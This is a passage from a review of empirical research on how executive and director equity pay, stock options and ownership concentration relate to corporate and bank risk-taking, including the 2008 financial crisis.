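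By this measure, risk fell by about 8% more at the companies that had relied on options. These companies closed riskier lines of business and opened safer ones with poorer growth prospects, while their total investment hardly changed. This may be why Hayes and colleagues found so little change in investment. But the measure misses any risks a company takes within a line of business. Companies that relied heavily on options may also have been younger and riskier than the others, and might have become safer as they matured.

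*The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* provides a narrower test with a better comparison group. Bakke and colleagues compared oil and gas producers that had paid their chief executives in options with similar producers that had not, or that had already chosen to report options as an expense. After the rule changed, the first group hedged far more than the others. Hedging is a deliberate choice to reduce risk, whereas volatility also reflects events that managers cannot control. Smith and Stulz had predicted this result twenty years earlier.

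Together, these experiments make it likely that moderate option grants lead executives to take more risk. They don't establish a reliable size for the effect, and they provide little evidence about very large grants, where the magnification effect could dominate. Shue and Townsend limit their own conclusion to increases of about 10–15%. But Carline and colleagues cite work by Katharina Lewellen in which managers with options chose lower volatility and less debt.

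### Options for outside directors

All of this evidence concerns executives, who can change a company's strategy or borrowing themselves. Outside directors can approve or block such changes but depend on executives to propose them. Bryan and Klein (2004), in *Non-Management Director Options, Board Characteristics, and Future Firm Investments and Performance*, tested whether directors' options matter too, using more than 5,200 yearly observations of US companies from 1997 to 2002.

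Companies that gave outside directors more of their pay in options increased research and capital spending more the following year and had more volatile share prices. These links remained after adjusting for the chief executive's options and features of the board. The companies also earned higher profits, so Bryan and Klein think the options encouraged directors to support worthwhile investments that timid managers might have avoided. The pattern for restricted stock was different, which is consistent with shares encouraging less risk-taking than options.

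Selection is a severe problem. Bryan and Klein found that companies with better investment opportunities and less debt gave directors more options. A company with a promising new technology may grant options, raise its research budget and have a volatile share price, all because of the technology. Bryan and Klein used a statistical method intended to separate cause from effect, but they had no natural experiment.

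The grants were also small, averaging $77,000 a year for directors who received options. Under the Black–Scholes assumptions used earlier, such a grant has a vega of about $1,300, so a ten-point rise in volatility would add about $13,000 to its value. Several years of grants would add up to more, but few directors would knowingly endanger a company for such a sum. Since few large companies still grant options to directors, the results for restricted stock are probably more relevant to boards today.

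### Shares without options

The evidence on plain shares is weaker. None of these natural experiments changed executives' shareholdings without also changing their options, so researchers have to infer the effect of shares from delta, which also depends on options. The most informative case is the carcinogen listings, where, with vega held constant, executives with higher deltas did more to protect their companies, as the theory of concentrated wealth predicts.

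*Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010), an earlier study of such listings, examined how companies respond to the risk of large legal liabilities. According to the summary by Gormley and colleagues in the later paper, companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that generated plenty of cash, and they did more to reduce risk where top managers owned a larger fraction of the shares. Share prices fell when companies announced the purchases. The managers seem to have been protecting their own wealth at other shareholders' expense, as Amihud and Lev had argued.

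In companies that are not close to failure, a large shareholding probably makes an executive more cautious, while a moderate option grant probably makes an executive bolder. Outside directors usually have too little at stake for either effect to be strong, unless they are also founders or large investors.

An executive's caution also does not necessarily protect people outside the company. After a chemical turned out to cause cancer, buying a profitable business in another industry made bankruptcy less likely, but it did nothing for the workers who had already handled the chemical.

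## Bank chief executives' holdings and losses in the 2008 crisis

The effect of a large shareholding is harder to predict at a bank than at an ordinary company, because bank shareholders may want more risk. The 2008 crisis allows a comparison between banks because it hit nearly all US banks at once, and their chief executives entered it with very different stakes.

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from what happened to bank executives in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, emphasise how much chief executives lost when bank shares collapsed, and infer that these executives believed in what they were doing. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, point to the money that executives of two failed banks had taken out beforehand, and argue that this gave them a reason to take too much risk.

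### What chief executives owned in 2006

Fahlenbrach and Stulz identified 98 large US lenders at the end of 2006 and had full data on the chief executive's pay and holdings for 95. The sample included regional banks, Citigroup, investment banks such as Lehman Brothers, and mortgage lenders such as Countrywide. By the end of 2008, 18 of the 95 had left the stock exchange, 12 through mergers and six through bankruptcy or a breach of listing rules.

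Each chief executive's stake includes the value of their shares, restricted ones among them, and an estimated value for their options. The median stake was worth $35.6 million and the average $87.5 million. A typical stake was worth about eight times the chief executive's pay that year. The largest stakes belonged to James Cayne of Bear Stearns ($1.06 billion) and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers ($912 million). The median loss from a 1% fall in the share price (delta) would have been $468,000, about nine times the median loss of $53,100 from a one-percentage-point fall in the share price's volatility (vega).

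Most of these holdings were voluntary. Companies with ownership targets usually asked for shares worth three to five times the executive's salary, while the median chief executive held more than 25 times their salary. Many also held options they could have exercised but had not.

### Larger stakes and worse returns

Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared each chief executive's delta at the end of 2006 with the return on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. They controlled for the bank's size, its 2006 share return, the ratio of its equity's book value to market value, and the executive's vega and cash bonus. Across 88 banks, a delta one standard deviation higher, or nearly five times as large, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. By the same estimate, a delta twice as large was associated with a return about four points lower.

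This result is fairly weak statistically. If delta and returns were unrelated, chance would produce a link this strong between 5% and 10% of the time. But the result does not depend on Bear Stearns and Lehman. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz left out all the investment banks and controlled for capital, the gap widened to about 12 points and the evidence for it strengthened. They also found that banks whose chief executives had a delta one standard deviation higher had a return on equity 10.5 points lower over the five quarters to September 2008.

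Banks also did somewhat worse where the chief executive owned a larger percentage of the shares, but that link could easily be due to chance. Vega and cash bonuses had no reliable link with share returns once the estimates controlled for other bank characteristics, nor did the incentives of the next four executives. By contrast, each extra percentage point in the ratio of core capital to risk-adjusted assets went with a share return nearly four points higher.

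These findings are evidence against both popular explanations of the crisis. Banks whose chief executives had the most at stake did no better than others, as would have been expected if the problem were that executives' interests differed from their shareholders'. Critics who held that view wanted to tie pay more closely to long-term performance. Banks whose chief executives had a high vega also did no worse than the rest, although other critics had blamed stock options.

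Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives with larger stakes took risks that looked profitable for shareholders but turned out badly. This would explain why larger deltas went with worse returns, and it also fits risk-shifting. The study measures how shareholders and banks fared, so it cannot show whether the risks were worth taking once everyone's losses are counted.

Another limitation is that vega, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge, leaves out executives' plain shares, which may also reward risk-taking at heavily indebted banks. *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis* (Luo and Song, 2012) describes a study by Marc Chesney and colleagues that addressed this. The study found that the losses banks recorded on their assets in the crisis were not linked to ordinary vega, but were linked to how much executives stood to gain from volatility in the bank's assets,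 rather than in its share price.

### Executives who kept their shares

Chief executives who knew that disaster was coming would have had reason to sell their shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz followed 80 bank chief executives who were still in office in September 2007, and found that the executives sold only about 2% of their shares in most quarters of 2007 and 2008. New grants roughly replaced what they sold. More than three-quarters reported no sales apart from shares they sold immediately after exercising options. US rules also require executives to report financial contracts that protect them against a fall in their own company's shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for such contracts and found none.

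The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares, about half of their value at the end of 2006. The median loss was $5.1 million, or roughly two years' pay. These figures exclude losses on options and any losses after an executive left the job. They miss part of Cayne's loss because he stepped down in January 2008, two months before Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal.

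Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives did not foresee the crisis and had not knowingly sacrificed the long term for the short term.

### What the Bear Stearns and Lehman executives had taken out

Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, but argue that losses at the end of the period do not alone show how the executives fared overall. In *Paid to Fail* (2010), a short summary of their study, they criticise the "standard narrative" that the executives' wealth disappeared along with their firms. Their study adds up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman received from 2000 to 2008, excluding salaries.

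| $ million, in January 2009 prices | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Other holdings left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total received | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

Both firms' shares roughly quadrupled between January 2000 and January 2007. Shareholders who held until the end lost most of their money, but the executives did not. The boards had paid executives large bonuses for record profits, and neither firm's pay rules required them to return any of the bonuses when the profits turned into losses.

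Both firms made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. But most had been there so long that they could sell an older batch every year, so they always had a reason to care about the current share price. Some of Lehman's options could be exercised sooner, once the share price passed certain levels.

At Bear Stearns, the evidence that executives cashed out is much weaker for Cayne, the chief executive, than for the executives just below him. Cayne received $388 million, only $28 million more than his holdings had been worth at the start, while the other four executives together received $636 million more than their starting holdings. Cayne sold fewer than half as many shares as he still held at the end, while the three colleagues with complete data sold nearly five times as many as they kept.

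Bebchuk and colleagues do not claim to show that pay changed any decision. They also mention the argument that Wall Street bonuses were in effect largely salary, and that firms would have paid them even after poor results. If that is true, the bonuses gave executives little incentive of any kind.

### Richard Fuld's gains and losses

The two sides disagree most clearly about Fuld, who ran Lehman throughout the period. Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that he took out $62 million in cash bonuses and $461 million from shares and options, a total of $523 million. When Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, he still held most or all of 10.8 million shares that had been worth $931 million at their peak in February 2007.

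Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, agree with Bebchuk and colleagues that incentives are important, but their own calculation for Fuld has the opposite sign.

| $ million | Compared with holdings in 2000 | Compared with losses in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash taken out, 2000–2008 | 523 | 485 |
| Amount subtracted | 301 | 796 |
| Result | +222 | −311 |

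The two estimates of cash differ a little because of method, such as whether to include salary. Most of the gap comes from what each paper subtracts from the cash. Bebchuk and colleagues subtract the value of Fuld's holdings in early 2000 and find that he came out ahead. Bhagat and Bolton subtract his losses on shares in 2008 and find that they exceeded everything he had taken out.

Someone who accepts Fahlenbrach and Stulz's argument would say that Fuld kept about $900 million in wealth that depended on Lehman's survival. Bebchuk and colleagues would answer that he had already taken out more than half a billion dollars in cash, which he would keep even if Lehman collapsed. Measuring Fuld's incentives directly requires comparing what he could expect to receive under a risky policy with what he could expect under a safer one, and neither total does this.

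Suppose a policy in 2006 would have raised Lehman's share price by 10% for that year only. Fuld made about $109 million from shares and options in 2006, so the policy would have added about $11 million. The policy would have been a bad deal for him if it also created more than a 1.2% chance of losing the $900 million. By then, he had little to gain from a brief boost to the share price that endangered the firm.

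A risky policy adopted in 2000 would have been more tempting. Suppose it doubled the share price for the whole period but might end in collapse in 2008. With the same pattern of sales under a safe policy, Fuld would have made about $230 million from selling and kept shares worth about $465 million. Under the risky policy, he would have made $461 million from selling even if Lehman collapsed, and kept shares worth $931 million if it survived. On average, the risky policy would have paid him more if the chance of collapse was below about 75%. For a shareholder who never sold, the threshold would have been 50%.

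This example ignores bonuses and any dislike of risk, and nobody knows how much of Lehman's rise came from taking more risk. But it shows that regular selling can make an executive willing to take more risk than a long-term shareholder would, even if the executive still has a fortune in the company. It also shows why a stake measured at the end of 2006 may be a poor guide to the incentives executives had when their banks made the decisions that later ruined them.

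### Trading at 14 large institutions

Bhagat and Bolton extended the comparison from two firms to 14 institutions at the centre of the crisis. From 2000 to 2008, their chief executives bought shares in their own companies 73 times, for $36 million, and sold shares 2,048 times, for nearly $3.5 billion. They also paid about $1.7 billion to exercise options, and often sold the resulting shares immediately.

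Bhagat and Bolton ask whether these executives knowingly took bad risks. They imagine a trading strategy that makes $500 million in five years out of six and loses $5 billion in the sixth, for an average loss of about $417 million a year. If investors think the bad year would cost only $1 billion, they will expect an average profit of $250 million a year and bid up the share price. An executive who knows the true size of the loss can sell shares at that price for several years before the loss occurs.

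They argue that in that case the executives should have come out ahead over the whole period while long-term shareholders lost, whereas both should have lost if the danger had surprised everyone. The 14 institutions' chief executives received $2.66 billion in cash from salaries, bonuses and net share sales between 2000 and 2008. They lost $2.01 billion on their shares in 2008, so as a group they were $649 million ahead.

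Whether the group came out ahead depends heavily on the starting date. It is only about $50 million ahead counting from 2002, and $412 million behind counting from 2004, though it would be ahead from 2004 without Lehman. An executive who worked at a successful bank for years, earned a high salary and sold some shares to spread the risk would also come out ahead, whether or not the bank's strategy was sound. Bhagat and Bolton accept that the need to spread risk explains some of the selling.

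Bhagat and Bolton also compared the 14 lenders with others. From 2000 to 2008, the median chief executive at the 14 made net sales equal to 60% of the value of the shares held at the start. The figure was 18% at 49 lenders that received government rescue money later, and 4% at 37 that received none. Shareholders did best at the lenders that received none. This fits the idea that executives who keep their shares run safer banks, but Bhagat and Bolton had chosen the 14 because of their part in the crisis. The 14 were also much larger, and if they paid executives more heavily in shares, those executives would have had more to sell.

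In the draft, Bhagat and Bolton wrote that pay incentives "led to excessive risk-taking". In the published version, *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (2014), they wrote that incentives "are correlated with" it. The later wording better describes what they found.

Their theory also holds only if investors misunderstand the risks. If investors had known how bad the sixth year could be, the share price would have fallen as soon as the bank adopted the strategy, and its executives could not have sold at an inflated price. Fahlenbrach and Stulz similarly argue that if share prices properly reflect a bank's long-term prospects, an executive with a large delta has good reason to care about the long term, even when free to sell tomorrow.

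### What a large loss can show

Both sides agree that the executives' losses and their failure to sell are good evidence that they did not expect a collapse in 2007 or 2008. It is less clear that the losses show the executives had good incentives. As in Bebchuk and Spamann's roulette example, someone can know that a strategy is dangerous and still bet on it, in this case by keeping their shares.

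Suppose a strategy raises a bank's share price by 20% in a normal year but carries a 10% chance each year of making the shares worthless. The average return is 8% a year, which would satisfy many investors. An executive who understood these odds might keep every share, despite a 41% chance of losing everything within five years. If the bank then failed, this executive and one who had never noticed the danger would both have large losses and no suspicious sales. The 8% average leaves out what depositors, lenders and taxpayers would lose in a failure.

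Another possibility is that the executives misjudged the risks. This is the most natural explanation for why so many kept their shares, but it gives little support to the view that owners monitor more carefully. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that these executives had stronger reasons than most people to understand what their banks were doing. If they still missed the danger, stakes worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars did not make them careful enough.

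### Whether risky firms simply pay more

Bear Stearns, Lehman, Countrywide and the insurer AIG all paid their executives unusually well for firms of their size and type, and all four collapsed or needed rescuing. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) argue in *Yesterday's Heroes* that the risk may have caused the high pay, rather than the reverse.

Their reasoning starts with an executive who dislikes risk and must own part of the company as an incentive to work hard. The company has to pay extra to make up for the uncertainty. In their model,

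extra pay = ½ × γ × β² × σ²,

where γ measures how much the executive dislikes risk, β is the fraction of the company the executive owns, and σ is the typical swing in the company's results. If an executive needs an extra $100,000 to accept a given stake in a steady bank, the same stake in a bank with swings twice as large would require $400,000.

A risky bank could save money by giving its executives smaller stakes, but in this model the best stake also depends on how much the executives' effort adds to the bank's results. If results vary twice as much and effort also adds twice as much, the best stake stays the same. The bank then has to pay more in total, even though the stakes did not create the risk.

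Cheng and colleagues tested this on 349 US banks, securities firms and insurers from 1992 to 2008. After adjusting for firm size and type, they found that pay was about 18% higher at firms whose beta had been one standard deviation higher the year before. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the whole stock market. The fraction of the company that insiders owned had little connection with the previous year's risk. Riskier firms also earned more from each dollar of assets, which fits the idea that effort mattered more there.

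To make it less likely that pay had caused the risk they measured, they looked at how risky each firm's shares were in the year it joined the stock exchange, on average around 1987. Firms that were riskier then still paid more many years later. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because pay practices also last a long time. A firm that already rewarded gambling when it joined the exchange would show the same pattern. The model also assumes that managers do not control their firm's risk, which is the point in dispute.

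The study weakens the claim that entrenched executives imposed high pay and high risk on unwilling shareholders. Cheng and colleagues found no link between pay or risk and standard measures of managers' protection from takeovers. Large institutional investors owned more of the risky, high-paying firms than of others. *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, summarizes Cheng's view that the executives were "highly paid servants" who did what shareholders wanted.

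This is also a problem for Bhagat and Bolton's theory, since professional investors who sought out these firms probably had some idea they were risky. High-paying firms did better than others from 1995 to 2000, when markets boomed, and worse from 2001 to 2008. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for beta, pay was no longer statistically linked to returns in either period. Investors seem to have bought shares that magnified the market's gains and losses.

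Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result has a similar difficulty. They measured stakes before the crisis, but a bank's line of business may have determined both the size of the stake and the later losses. Cheng and colleagues found that firms that were riskier when they first listed later had somewhat larger insider stakes. They also mention later work by Fahlenbrach, Stulz and Robert Prilmeier, which found that the same financial firms tend to do badly from one crisis to the next. A bank in a risky business could therefore have had a chief executive with a large stake and done very badly in 2008, even if the stake had no effect on its results.

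### Other estimates of pay and bank risk

Several broader studies do link equity pay to risk. In *Did Executive Compensation Encourage Extreme Risk-Taking in Financial Institutions*, Kogut and Harnal followed 117 financial firms from 1995 to 2008 and found that restricted stock and options raised a firm's estimated probability of default, while cash bonuses lowered it. *Bank executive compensation structure, risk taking and the financial crisis* has a different result for bonuses, linking bank risk to larger shares of both short-term and long-term incentive pay.

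Luo and Song questioned whether vega was the right way to study options, so they used the dollar value of chief executives' options in a sample of 242 banks from 1993 to 2011. Banks whose chief executives had more valuable options took more risk, but their shareholders did not earn higher returns. These banks also performed worse and were more likely to fail during the crisis. The link came from options that executives could already exercise, while their shareholdings made no difference.

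Luo and Song infer that options are most dangerous when their holder can cash them in quickly, which supports Bebchuk and colleagues' argument. But exercisable options are usually older, so they would have gained most from the rise in bank shares before the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that only 12% of the options granted before 2007 had an exercise price above the market price at the end of 2006. Valuable options may therefore indicate that a bank had grown quickly during the boom, and such a bank might well have done badly in the crash however its chief executive was paid.

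## Bank directors' holdings and shareholder power in the 2008 crisis

A chief executive's stake is only part of a bank's ownership. Directors can reject the executive's plans, and a shareholder with enough votes can replace the directors. If shareholders gain from gambles whose losses fall on lenders, the riskiest banks should be those where shareholders have the most power. International studies largely support this prediction, but among the largest US banks, those whose directors owned more shares seem to have been safer.

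### Banks with a powerful owner

Laeven and Levine (2008), in *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking*, collected data on 296 banks, covering up to ten of the largest listed banks in each of 48 countries. They counted a bank as having a large owner if someone controlled at least 10% of the votes in 2001, directly or through other companies, and as widely held otherwise. On average, 71% of a country's banks had a large owner.

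They measured the largest owner's power and incentive together, as the fraction of the bank's profits that belonged to that owner. For example, someone who owns half of a holding company that owns 40% of a bank is entitled to 20% of the bank's profits. Widely held banks scored zero.

Their main measure of risk was the z-score, which resembles the distance from default described earlier but uses the bank's accounts:

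z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets.

Suppose a bank earns an average of 1% on its assets, has capital equal to 8% of its assets, and has a standard deviation of returns of 0.5 percentage points. Its z-score is 18, meaning its return would have to fall 18 standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital. A higher score therefore means a safer bank.

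Banks with more powerful owners had lower z-scores. An increase of 28 percentage points (one standard deviation) in the largest owner's share of profits would lower a typical bank's z-score from about 16 to about 11. When Laeven and Levine compared only banks in the same country, the link was about half as strong, with weaker statistical evidence. The link was also weaker in countries whose laws protect small shareholders well. Laeven and Levine expected this, because shareholders with strong legal rights have less need of a dominant owner to make managers do what shareholders want.

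Harold Demsetz's objection applies here, since risky banks may attract large owners. The timing does not rule this out, because the z-scores cover 1996 to 2001 and the ownership data are from 2001. Laeven and Levine found the same link with z-scores from 2002 to 2004, though for far fewer banks. They also found that ownership rarely changed between 2001 and 2005 unless a bank merged. The link was stronger when they predicted each bank's ownership from that of other banks in the same country. But this method fails if something about a country, such as weak courts, leads to both concentrated ownership and risky banking. They call the results "initial, descriptive findings" and ask readers to treat them cautiously.

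### When a safety rule adds risk

Laeven and Levine put more weight on how ownership changes the effect of regulation. Rules on bank capital are supposed to make banks safer by giving owners more to lose. Where the rules were one standard deviation stricter, risk was 0.3 standard deviations lower at widely held banks but 0.2 higher at banks with an owner entitled to half the profits. A straight line between those estimates suggests that stricter rules go from reducing risk to increasing it when an owner is entitled to about 30% of the profits.

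They suggest that a capital rule may force the bank to raise money without forcing its dominant owner to invest more. The rule also makes the bank less rewarding to own, and an owner with enough power can make up for this by choosing riskier loans and investments. Managers of a widely held bank have less reason to do so.

Other rules followed the same pattern. Limits on activities outside lending, such as selling insurance or dealing in securities, were associated with more risk at banks that had a large owner but made no clear difference at widely held banks. The deposit insurance result mentioned earlier was similar.

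These patterns make it harder to attribute the study's results entirely to selection. If risky banks simply attracted large owners, there would be no obvious reason for stricter capital rules to go with less risk at one kind of bank and more at the other. Still, a government may choose to tighten its rules because banks with dominant owners have already caused trouble.

### Boards that met the usual standards

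Most large US banks have no dominant owner, so shareholders have to rely on the board. Before the crisis, investors and their advisers largely agreed that a good board had plenty of independent directors, properly composed committees and open reporting. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, found that large banks with such boards generally did worse in the crisis.

Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* describes a study of 164 banks in 32 countries, each with more than $50 billion in assets. The researchers scored the banks' boards using data from Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The average bank's shares returned 32% in 2006 and lost 52% between July 2007 and December 2008. The quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis lost 85%, after returning 39% in 2006, while the quarter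 that did best lost 15%, after returning 26%.

Beltratti and Stulz see this reversal as a sign that shareholder-friendly boards had backed risks that investors liked at the time. The direct evidence on risk is less clear. The published paper, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), reports only that banks with such boards "were not less risky before the crisis", but in slides on the work, Stulz (2012) reports that these banks were closer to default in 2006.

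A high score on this index means that a board was set up to serve shareholders, not that its directors owned many shares. The study therefore tests whether serving shareholders well keeps a bank safe, and by this evidence it does not. Banks that entered the crisis with more capital and more deposits did fare better.

### Independent directors and new capital

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, examined why such boards did badly. They studied 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with assets above $10 billion, and measured share returns from January 2007 to September 2008, which averaged −29%. After adjusting for country, type of business, size, debt and the previous year's return, they found that returns were 4 percentage points lower for every extra 10 points of board independence, and 3 points lower for every extra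 10 points of ownership by institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds.

These two results have different explanations. Firms with more institutional ownership had taken more risk before the crisis. At the end of 2006, a firm with ten percentage points more institutional ownership had an estimated probability of default about 14% higher, on average, and its share price was more volatile. This fits risk-shifting by diversified investors.

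Firms with more independent boards, by contrast, had not been noticeably riskier, but they raised more new capital once the crisis began. Much of the benefit of new capital in a crisis goes to lenders, as in the earlier example of a bank that had already taken its gamble. The market's reaction to 54 announcements of share sales fits this explanation. Over three days, the firms' share prices fell by about 2% relative to the world market, and the cost of insuring their debt against default also fell.

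When Erkens and colleagues left out the 57 firms that had raised capital, the link between board independence and poor returns was no longer statistically significant. They also matched each of the 57 with a firm that had done equally badly up to that point but had not raised capital. During the crisis, 2% of the firms that raised capital left the stock exchange, compared with 11% of the matched firms.

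So the independent directors may have looked like poor monitors because they did something useful, which was to protect lenders. A study that judges boards by share returns will count that as a failure. But they may have acted because regulators were pressing weak banks to raise capital, rather than out of concern for lenders. The study also counted every director who was not a full-time employee as independent, a loose definition that would include a large investor's representative.

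Erkens and colleagues also tested ownership by large shareholders and by insiders. Firms with a shareholder who held more than 10% of the votes had somewhat more volatile shares before the crisis, but their returns during the crisis were no worse. The percentage of shares held by insiders was not clearly linked to returns either.

### Directors who understood finance

After the crisis, reformers complained that too few bank directors understood what their banks were doing. JPMorgan Chase had 12 independent directors when the crisis began, and only two had financial expertise as defined in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010). The paper counted directors as experts if they worked in a financial firm, had a finance job elsewhere, taught finance or a related subject, or invested professionally. In its sample of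 US banks with more than $1 billion in assets, experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the banks had none.

Banks with more financial experts on their boards tended to do worse in the crisis. A one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of experts went with a share return about 5 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 40%. Once Minton and colleagues adjusted for property lending and sources of funding, the link held only among the larger banks. Before the crisis, the larger banks with more experts had held less capital and had more volatile shares, though they had not lent more against property. The published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), reaches the same conclusion about risk and finds a weak link between expertise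 and better performance before the crisis.

Directors' expertise could lead banks to take more risk in at least two ways. Experts may see more clearly that shareholders profit from gambles when the government backs the bank. They may also feel comfortable with complicated investments that would worry other directors. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) raised both possibilities but did not test them. They did examine a third, that powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve risky plans, and found no evidence for it.

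Banks that wanted to take risks may also have recruited experts to help them do it, and might have done even worse without them. The results also seem to depend on how expertise is defined. Minton and colleagues mention a study by Fernandes and Fich that counted directors' years of banking experience and produced very different results.

The results for board independence were again the opposite. In the 2010 draft, banks with a higher proportion of independent directors had less volatile shares and were more likely to receive government rescue money. Receiving rescue money may be a sign of weakness, but the money was also a relatively cheap source of capital, so the rescue result is compatible with Erkens and colleagues' findings on new share sales.

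Regulators who want safer banks therefore cannot count on directors' expertise alone, since a director who understands a gamble may approve it because it is good for shareholders. Share ownership is a separate matter from expertise, and none of these studies of boards measured it for outside directors alone.

### What directors owned

Bhagat and Bolton applied the method of their wider study to the 100 largest US financial institutions, again comparing the median director's holding with the return on assets over the next two years.

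| Banks, by median director's holding | Holding, 2007–2009 | Later return on assets, 2007–2009 group | Later return on assets, 1998–2001 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | $130,000 | −1.70% | 1.05% |
| Second quarter | $927,000 | −0.49% | 1.09% |
| Third quarter | $1,781,000 | 0.06% | 1.12% |
| Highest quarter | $19,999,000 | 0.64% | 1.12% |

In this simple comparison, banks' return on assets barely varied with directors' holdings in the earlier period. During the crisis, the top and bottom quarters differed by 2.3 percentage points, a very large gap for banks, which typically earn about 1% on their assets. After adjusting for other characteristics, Bhagat and Bolton found a positive link between directors' holdings and returns in both periods.

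They also found that banks whose directors owned more stock were safer the following year. Across the whole study, a one-standard-deviation increase in the median director's holding was associated with a 10.6% higher z-score and a 9.6% greater distance from default, a measure that uses market prices as well as accounts. In their simplest estimates, doubling the holding was associated with a z-score about 5% higher in 2000–2006 and about 9% higher in 2007–2009.

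The holdings may have given directors a reason to restrain their chief executives. Bhagat and Bolton report that where directors owned more, the chief executive sold fewer shares, net of purchases, the following year. A board might well discourage such sales, but the same pattern would appear if the directors and the chief executive were both optimistic about the bank.

### Falling share prices and shrinking stakes

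The problem noted earlier with measuring holdings in dollars is more basic, and in a crisis it arises because share prices fall. Suppose a director owns 50,000 shares and the price falls from $40 to $10 because investors expect losses on mortgages. The holding shrinks from $2 million to $500,000 even though the director has sold nothing. When the losses reach the bank's accounts a year later, the data show a small stake followed by losses, although the stake was small because investors expected those losses.

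Bhagat and Bolton's estimates are exposed to this problem because they compare each bank with itself over time. The researchers measured holdings a year before risk and adjusted for the bank's market value relative to its book value. Those steps help, but probably not enough, because investors often mark down a bank's shares well before the damage appears in its accounts. The problem should be worst in 2007–2009, when the link between holdings and the z-score was strongest.

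The contrast with chief executives makes this explanation more plausible. Bhagat and Bolton took their list of institutions from Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who had found that banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives had more at stake. Directors' and chief executives' stakes therefore seem to have had opposite effects at much the same banks. The difference may be real, because a chief executive chooses the strategy and a director mainly checks it. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief executive's stake only at the end of 2006, before bank shares collapsed, whereas Bhagat and Bolton measured directors' stakes every year. Using directors' stakes from the end of 2006 would make the comparison fairer.

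Bhagat and Bolton tried to address reverse causation with the same two methods they used in their wider study. When they predicted directors' holdings from the proportion of serving chief executives on the board, the link between holdings and safety grew stronger, but the earlier objection to that method still applies. When they kept only banks whose chief executive had not traded, the link between holdings and performance remained, but they report no such test for risk. Restricting the sample this way also does not remove the effect of a falling share price on the value of the stakes held by directors who never trade.

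Bhagat and Bolton list 409 observations for their 2007–2009 risk estimates, although 100 institutions can supply at most 300 yearly observations in three years. Their performance estimates for the same years use 281. This discrepancy is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures, though it does not show that the result is wrong.

### Diversified owners and directors with much to lose

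If large owners do make banks riskier while directors' stakes make them safer, the simplest explanation is that directors may have a larger share of their wealth in the bank than large investors do.

The difference shows up in the earlier gamble, in which a bank's owners could have $12 billion for certain or an even chance of $30 billion or nothing. A director whose shares are worth $2 million under the safe plan would have shares worth $5 million or nothing under the gamble. If the director judges gains and losses in proportion to total wealth, like the cautious executive in the earlier example, the choice depends on what else they own. They would prefer the safe plan if they had $1 million in other assets, but the gamble if they had $10 million. The two plans are equally attractive when the shares make up a third of the director's wealth under the safe plan.

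An equity stake of a given size can therefore make one director cautious and another bold. Directors of large banks are often wealthy, and $2 million may be a small part of what they own. Requiring the same minimum shareholding of everyone would then give the richest directors a reason to favour the gamble.

Laeven and Levine wanted to test this explanation but could not obtain data on owners' other wealth, so they used indirect measures. If concentrated wealth makes owners careful, the link between ownership and risk should weaken or reverse when the largest owner's stake is very big, or when the bank's founder or a descendant sits on the board. They found no sign of this in either case. These measures are crude, because a family can own half a bank and still have most of its money elsewhere. Bhagat and Bolton recorded the dollar value of directors' holdings in their bank, but not what share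 of each director's wealth those holdings made up. The most popular explanation for the two patterns therefore has little direct support.

Another possibility is that the studies measure different things. A shareholder with 30% of the votes can replace the managers. A director who owns $2 million of shares in a $50 billion bank holds 0.004% of it and still has one vote on the board. Laeven and Levine's measure reflects both power over the bank and money at risk, while Bhagat and Bolton's reflects almost entirely money at risk. Investors who want more risk could use their power to make a bank riskier, even if modest stakes make directors read the reports more carefully.

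The samples also differed. All ten US banks in Laeven and Levine's sample were widely held, so each scored zero for owner power, whatever its directors owned. The study therefore could not have detected the differences among US boards that Bhagat and Bolton examined. Bhagat and Bolton's figures also do not show what happens when a single investor dominates a bank. Both results could be right and still give no guidance on a director who is also a controlling shareholder.

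Selection could instead explain both patterns. Risky banks may need a large owner to watch them, and a bank's success makes its directors' shares more valuable. Both studies used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but neither had a natural experiment.

The evidence that powerful, diversified shareholders push banks towards risk is stronger than the evidence that directors' shareholdings make banks safer. Several studies with different samples support the first claim, including the earlier comparison of shareholder-controlled and manager-controlled US banks, and it does not depend on stakes that lose value when a bank gets into trouble. The second claim rests mainly on one set of estimates, and falling share prices could account for much of that result.

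## Whether holders take less risk when they must bear the losses

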